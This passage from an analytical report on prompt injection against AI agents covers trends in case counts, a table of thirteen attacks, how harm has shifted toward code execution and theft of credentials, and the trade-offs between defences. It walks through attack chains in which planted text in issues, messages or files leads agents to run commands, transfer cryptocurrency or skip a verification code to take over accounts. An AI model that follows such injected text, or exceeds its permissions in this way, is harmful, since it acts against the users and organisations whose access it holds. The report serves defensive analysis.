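Duplicates add to the difficulty. Tenet Security presented versions of its Sentry attack under two names, and Forcepoint and Unit 42 both reported the web page used to request $5,000 from agents. Databases also record different things, so one event may appear as an advisory in one, an incident in another and a malicious package in a third. Merging these databases requires matching entries by what happened, because the names and dates will often differ.

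### More reports, and probably more attempts

Reports of prompt injection have certainly increased. Brodt and colleagues list three cases from 2023, 12 from 2024, 17 from 2025 and four from January 2026. They chose which cases to include, so these counts are a rough guide at best, but OWASP's move from plausible threats to recorded ones is consistent with the increase.

Much of this increase would have happened even if criminals had done nothing new. More people are looking for flaws. OWASP's generative AI project reported more than 25,000 members in March 2026 and more than 30,000 in September (OWASP, 2026). Not all members are hunting for flaws, but the growth suggests how fast interest in the subject is rising. Researchers also have more products to test. Brodt and colleagues put none of their 15 cases from before 2025 in the coding assistant category, compared with seven of the 21 since.

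Evidence about attempts has to come from attackers' own material, such as planted web pages and malicious packages. Google measured a 32 percent rise in malicious pages over three months, and ESET measured a fivefold increase in malicious skills over half a year. Either increase could partly reflect a larger pool to search. But Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard only in late 2025, so the number of malicious skills on public marketplaces must have started close to zero, and by the following summer there were thousands. An increase in attempts is therefore well supported for skills and likely overall.

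More attempts in total do not necessarily mean more attempts per agent. If attempts rose by 32 percent while the number of agents in use doubled, each agent would face about a third fewer. Both figures are useful, because a company that runs ten times as many agents as last year should still expect more trouble in total. But no catalogue includes the number of agents or the amount of untrusted text they read, and without one of those, a rising count cannot show that using an agent has become more dangerous.

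### Completed attacks are too few to show a trend

Good evidence supports three completed attacks from 2026: Cline in February, Grok's wallet in May and the takeover of Instagram and Facebook accounts reported in June. Equally clear cases from 2025 are hard to find. The Amazon Q prompt has no known victim, and the Nx attackers were already running malware before they prompted any agent.

A theft from the trading bot AIXBT in March 2025 shows how uncertain the earlier count is. Brodt and colleagues mention it as an example of what prompts can do to agents that handle money, but the two news reports they cite differ in their headlines. Someone scammed the agent into sending 55.5 ether, according to the first, while the second attributes the theft to a hacker who gained unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard. If the second is right, the attacker may not have needed to fool the model.

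Even if the true number for 2025 is zero, three cases in 2026 are weak evidence of a rise. If each of the three had been equally likely to happen in either year, all of them would have fallen in 2026 one time in eight. A single confirmed theft from 2025 would weaken the comparison further.

The number of cases that become public is also several steps removed from the number of attacks that succeed:

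reported attacks = attempts × success rate × share that victims notice × share of those that they report

All four can change at once. If attempts tripled in a year while better models cut the success rate from 5 to 2 percent, completed attacks would rise by only a fifth. If better monitoring tools also helped victims notice one attack in ten instead of one in twenty, reports would grow by a factor of 2.4, mostly because of better detection. With other numbers, completed attacks could rise steeply while reports stayed flat.

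The share of attacks that anyone notices is probably low, since an agent can leak a file and still give its user a correct answer. All three clear cases from 2026 left public traces: a package on npm, a transfer on a blockchain and accounts whose owners could no longer log in. Quiet theft of documents leaves no comparable trace, so its absence from the catalogues is almost no evidence that it is rare. Companies may also keep a known theft secret, or discover that a password was stolen without learning that an agent leaked it.

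OWASP is right that the public count probably misses attacks, but if it missed the same share in 2024, the trend would be unchanged. Concluding that completed attacks are growing faster than reported ones requires a reason to think victims now miss a larger share of them. The spread of agents that work for hours without supervision might be such a reason, although security companies have also begun selling products that monitor agents. The catalogues do not establish that completed attacks are rising, but a rise remains plausible, mainly because attempts seem to be rising and more agents can run code or move money.

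### Worse outcomes in demonstrations, mixed losses in practice

Demonstrated attacks now have worse outcomes than they did in 2023. The three cases that Brodt and colleagues list for that year ended in stolen data, fraud or a manipulated answer. In 2024, one of 12 cases ended with the attacker's code running on a machine, and in 2025 and January 2026, four of 21 did. Others in the later period exposed a private service to the internet or put a hidden weakness into a software project. The change can be explained without better tricks, because researchers moved on to agents that could run commands, and the same kind of planted text could do more damage through them.

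The number of stages in an attack is a poor measure of its damage. Rehberger's October 2024 attack on Claude took three stages to give him control of a computer, while a Slack attack from the same year took four to copy messages from private channels. It would be better to compare the access the attacker gained or the money lost, but few catalogues record these consistently.

Losses from completed attacks do not show the same steady increase. The player who beat Freysa in 2024 kept about $47,000. The thief who emptied Grok's wallet took far more but returned all but roughly $35,000 to $40,000. The Cline attacker reached many more people than either but did them little harm. The damage attackers could have done, however, did increase. Freysa's player could win only the prize fund, whereas Cline's stolen credential let its holder put any program on the computers of everyone who installed the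 next release.

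## What the cases share and where the harm falls

Most of the 2026 cases with a detailed public record have a similar structure. An outsider puts text somewhere anyone can write, and an agent reads it while acting with someone else's permissions. An ordinary security weakness, such as a shared cache, then lets the attacker get further than the agent's action alone would allow. The table compares thirteen cases, starting with the three completed attacks.

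| Case | Entry point | Who could write there | What the agent could do | Ordinary weakness used next | Final harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands in a triage job | Build cache shared with the release job; npm token left active | Unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads | Completed; theft of the token partly inferred |
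| Grok's wallet | Message to Grok on X | Any X user | Post replies that Bankrbot treated as orders | No separate check on who had ordered a transfer | Cryptocurrency worth $174,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Completed |
| Meta support assistant | Support chat | Anyone | Change an account's email address and password | Verification code that the assistant could skip | Account takeovers | Completed |
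| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Instruction file | Unknown; possibly any website | Change its own settings, install packages | Packages that run code on installation | Installation blocked; settings possibly changed | Found attempt |
| Skills on skills.sh | Skill file | Any publisher | Read credentials on the user's computer | No review of later updates | Unknown | Found attempt |
| Fake Python library site | Hidden text on a web page | The site's owner | Make payments | None | No matching payment found | Found attempt |
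| CVs with hidden text | Job application | Any applicant | Recommend candidates | None | Unknown | Found attempt |
| ZombieAgent | Email or shared file | Anyone who could reach the user | Read the mailbox, save memories, open links | Link filter that allowed ready-made addresses | Private data | Demonstration |
| Reprompt | Link to Copilot | Anyone who could send a link | Read personal data and past conversations | Safeguard that covered only the first request | Private data | Demonstration |
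| Agentjacking | Sentry error report | Anyone who copied a public identifier | Run commands as the developer | Packages that run with the developer's permissions | Test package ran at over 100 organisations | Demonstration |
| Cloudflare logs | Blocked web request | Any visitor | Change a domain's settings | None | Domain redirected | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control | Pull request or issue | Often anyone with a GitHub account | Read keys, post on GitHub | Keys stored within the agent's reach | Published keys | Demonstration |
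| 0DIN repository | Setup notes | The repository's owner | Run setup commands | Script that ran whatever an outside source returned | Remote control of the computer | Demonstration |

None of these attackers needed special access to plant the text, except perhaps in the AGENTS.md case, where nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Developers can sometimes close the entry point, as Cline could have done by limiting its triage job to known contributors. But a job meant to answer strangers' bug reports would be of little use with that limit, and so would an email assistant that summarised only messages from known senders.

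In every row, the agent could do something that whoever wrote the text had no right to do directly. Claude ran commands for Cline's maintainers, Bankrbot moved money for the owner of Grok's wallet, and the coding agents in Tenet's tests used the developers' accounts.

The ordinary weakness varies most. In four cases (Cline, the AGENTS.md file, Agentjacking and the 0DIN repository), the attack relied on the agent starting a program. Ordinary software could then do the rest, and the model had no further chance to refuse. In ZombieAgent and Reprompt, the weakness was in the safeguards around the model, and the model took part in the theft from beginning to end. The ordinary weakness can be very cheap to exploit. Brodt and colleagues describe ForcedLeak, a July 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which an attacker could buy an expired web address for $5 and have the agent send customer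 records there because the address was still on the approved list.

The pattern may partly reflect which attacks become public, since a quiet leak leaves fewer traces than an altered package. Attacks without a conventional step are therefore probably missing from the completed cases more often than attacks with one.

### Cases that fit poorly

The Meta account takeovers are the clearest exception, because the assistant's ability to skip the verification code was both its permission and the weakness.

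In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent already had permission to change the domain's settings, so the attacker needed nothing else. The fake Python site attack required only a payment that the agent was free to make. A company that fixed every shared cache and cancelled every old token would still be exposed to both attacks. Hidden text in a CV involves hardly any chain, because the employer has already asked for a recommendation and the text is likely to make it misleading.

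In the skills and 0DIN repository cases, the agent followed text it was supposed to follow, so the attacks depended more on misplaced trust in the source than on a failure to separate instructions from data.

### Has the harm moved away from the model?

Security companies often say prompt injection has grown from a problem with chatbots' answers into a threat to computers and accounts. The list by Brodt and colleagues allows a rough test of this claim because it gives the final outcome of each of its 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. The table sorts the cases by their most serious harm. Infrastructure-layer harm here includes running code, altering a system, taking over an account, moving money, controlling a device and stealing a credential.

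| Period | Cases | Bad output only | Stolen data or messages | Infrastructure-layer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 (42%) |
| 2025 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 10 (59%) |
| January 2026 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A few of these classifications are debatable. The theft of a one-time login code from Microsoft 365 Copilot counts as infrastructure-layer harm because the code is a credential. An attack that spread between agents with no other reported result counts as bad output, while one that spread through code repositories counts as infrastructure-layer harm.

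The figures up to 2025 support the claimed shift. Infrastructure-layer harm rose from none of the cases to more than half, and attacks that produced only a bad answer disappeared from the list. Coding agents account for much of the rise. Of the seven attacks on coding assistants, all from 2025, two let the attacker run code, two exposed secrets or credentials, and one put a hidden weakness in a software project. Two attacks on Devin, an agent that programs largely on its own, ran an attacker's code and exposed a private service. The harm reached physical devices in one demonstration, where a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate smart-home equipment and spy on the user through Zoom.

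The three completed attacks of 2026 add some support, since they led to an unauthorised software release, stolen money and stolen accounts. Coding agents and build pipelines also put valuable credentials within an attacker's reach.

However, the rise between 2024 and 2025 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.46 in Fisher's exact test). Code execution was also possible before 2025, as Rehberger's October 2024 attack on Claude's computer-use tool showed. Two months earlier, researchers had shown that a prompt could make an application alter its own database.

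Data theft from office assistants, the older kind of harm, has also continued. All four cases from January 2026 ended in the theft of data from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Cowork and the assistant in Notion, a note-taking program. Four cases from one month are too few to show that the trend reversed.

The size of the shift also depends on how one classifies stolen documents. If they count as model-layer harm, like a leaked conversation, most harm was at the model layer until 2025. If they count as harm to the surrounding systems, because the files came from a mailbox or a company's storage, two of the three cases from 2023 had already harmed those systems, and the shift was mostly over before coding agents appeared on the list.

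Following one kind of product over time better tests whether the attacks themselves changed. Brodt and colleagues list eight attacks on workplace assistants between August 2024 and January 2026. Seven ended in stolen data, and the eighth took the login code. Claude's computer-use tool ran an attacker's code in October 2024 and again in December 2025. The worst outcome hardly changed within these products, so the overall rise came mainly from researchers turning to agents with more permissions.

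A company that replaces a chatbot with a coding agent still faces worse outcomes, even if attackers have learned nothing new. The evidence does not show that attackers have become better at turning a given agent's permissions into damage, and it suggests that developers could reverse much of this shift by giving agents less access.

### Can anyone fix the underlying flaw?

Proposals for doing so depend partly on whether the flaw is permanent. David C thinks developers should plan for the possibility that it is. He argues that no product can remove the risk, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL databases. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. Help Net Security wrote in July 2026 that the prevailing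 view among security researchers is that prompt injection cannot be prevented, though it did not cite a survey.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) treats the problem as unsolved but possibly temporary. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
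- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions or use another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes an agent makes, so it would apply to an agent tricked into deleting the baking club's recipes. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require approval before it writes to a stranger. Each option blocks the attack at a different point, and each removes something users might want.

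Cline's developers would probably have thought their triage job complied with the rule. It read strangers' text and could run commands, but it didn't appear to have access to anything very sensitive. On a strict reading, the key for using Claude might have counted as sensitive, but the more serious access came through the shared cache, which did not appear in the job's configuration. The rule therefore depends on developers knowing everything an agent can reach.

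Each bot in the Grok theft also seems to comply with the rule on its own. Grok read strangers' messages and posted replies but had no direct control over the money. Bankrbot controlled the money and could transfer it but was supposed to accept orders only from a wallet's owner. Connecting them let strangers' text reach the wallet, so a developer would have to apply the rule to both agents as one system.

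Meta's own support assistant seems to have had all three properties about seven months after the company published the rule. It accepted messages from strangers, had access to private accounts and could change their passwords. A verification code it could not skip would have been the kind of reliable check the rule requires.

### Limits from outside the model

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in five countries published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which employs David C, co-wrote the guidance, so it does not independently confirm his view.

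An agent's task can be a misleading guide to its risk. Sorting bug reports looks low-risk, but Cline's triage job gave an attacker a route to its releases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a more useful test based on the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For Cline, that outcome included a public release, because npm accepted the stolen token without requiring a maintainer's approval.

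Other parts of the joint guidance fit the cases better. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a system's designers, never the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. That would have stopped Meta's assistant from deciding to skip the code. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, which would have made the token stolen from Cline useless well before 17 February. A thief could still have used it immediately, so separating the triage job from the release job would have been stronger protection.

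David C passes on a simpler principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, it should keep only the permissions that person has. A stranger on GitHub had no right to run commands for Cline, so Claude would have lost that ability when it read the stranger's issue. An X user could not spend from Grok's wallet, so Grok could not have done so when replying to that user. The principle addresses the feature that nearly all the cases share, but it can keep an agent from doing its job. In the Agentjacking tests, the developer wanted the agent to read error reports that anyone could submit and then fix the errors. If the agent lost permission to run commands after reading a report, it could describe a fix but not test it.

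In a less restrictive design, the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Brodt and colleagues explain that injected text then cannot add new tools to the plan, although it can still affect the details passed to the tools already in it. For Cline, the plan might have been to read an issue and write a reply, with no step for installing a package. The design works less well for debugging, where the next step depends on the contents of the error report. Attackers have also bypassed it by planting an instruction that takes effect only when the user says something later in the conversation.

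### Where training helps

Model developers try to stop the attack earlier, at the point where the model would follow the injected instructions. They train models on examples of such instructions and teach them to give some sources more authority than others. Test results have improved, and unlike limits on permissions, training can also protect the model's answers. For example, a hidden sentence in a CV can influence a hiring agent's recommendation, and an employer can't prevent this by limiting permissions because the agent has to be able to make recommendations.

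The developers do not claim that training is enough. OpenAI describes a coding agent that finds text in a repository telling it to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI concludes that "Instructions alone are a weak defense" and recommends rules outside the agent that block such changes, so that the agent might still propose something harmful but could not put it into use. The government agencies recommend training against attacks and filters for injected text alongside their limits on access. Nearly everyone in the dispute wants both kinds of protection, and they differ mainly on how far a company should relax the limits as models become better trained.

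The table shows how several remedies would probably have affected four of the attacks. The first row is marked "possibly" because the same attacks have not been tested on a more resistant model.

| Remedy | Cline | Grok's wallet | Meta accounts | Agentjacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More resistant model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Permissions no greater than the author's | Stops the package installation | Stops the transfer | Stops the password change | Stops the package, but also many genuine fixes |
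| Rule of Two | Works only if developers notice the cache | Works only if it covers both bots | Works if the code is compulsory | Works if the developer rejects the package |
| Compulsory approval of the final action | Stops the release, if npm enforces it | Stops the transfer, if the owner refuses | Stops the password change | Depends on what the developer can see |
| Short-lived credentials | Stops delayed use of the token | No effect | No effect | Limits later use of stolen keys |
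| Isolation from other systems | Stops the route through the cache | No effect unless it separates the bots | No effect | Limits what a program can steal |

Limiting an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it was reading would have stopped all four attacks, but it would have made the debugging agent much less useful. Short-lived credentials and isolation help mainly when an attack continues from the agent into ordinary software. They do little when the agent itself has permission to cause the harm, as in the account takeovers.

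Approval is less reliable than the table may suggest. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because nobody is there to respond. Some checks do not need a person's judgement. A bank could enforce a payment limit, or npm could accept releases only from an approved job, whatever the agent requests.

Monitoring could also have interrupted the Cline attack. David C recommends watching for failed actions, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly jobs that began more than two weeks before the unauthorised release, and Cline could have found them in its own logs. Such a warning would have helped less in the Grok theft, which took only one transfer.

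Stronger protection usually has greater drawbacks. Brodt and colleagues assess 21 kinds of defence and count only two as full prevention: separating instructions from data, and running the agent's actions in an isolated environment. They rate both as difficult to deploy and say both seriously restrict what the system can do. A third kind, fixed rules on which tools and actions an agent may use, can prevent attacks or only make them less likely, depending on how strict the rules are. A developer who wants an agent to read anything and act without supervision has to rely on the remaining defences, which can make an attack less likely or less damaging but cannot rule it out.
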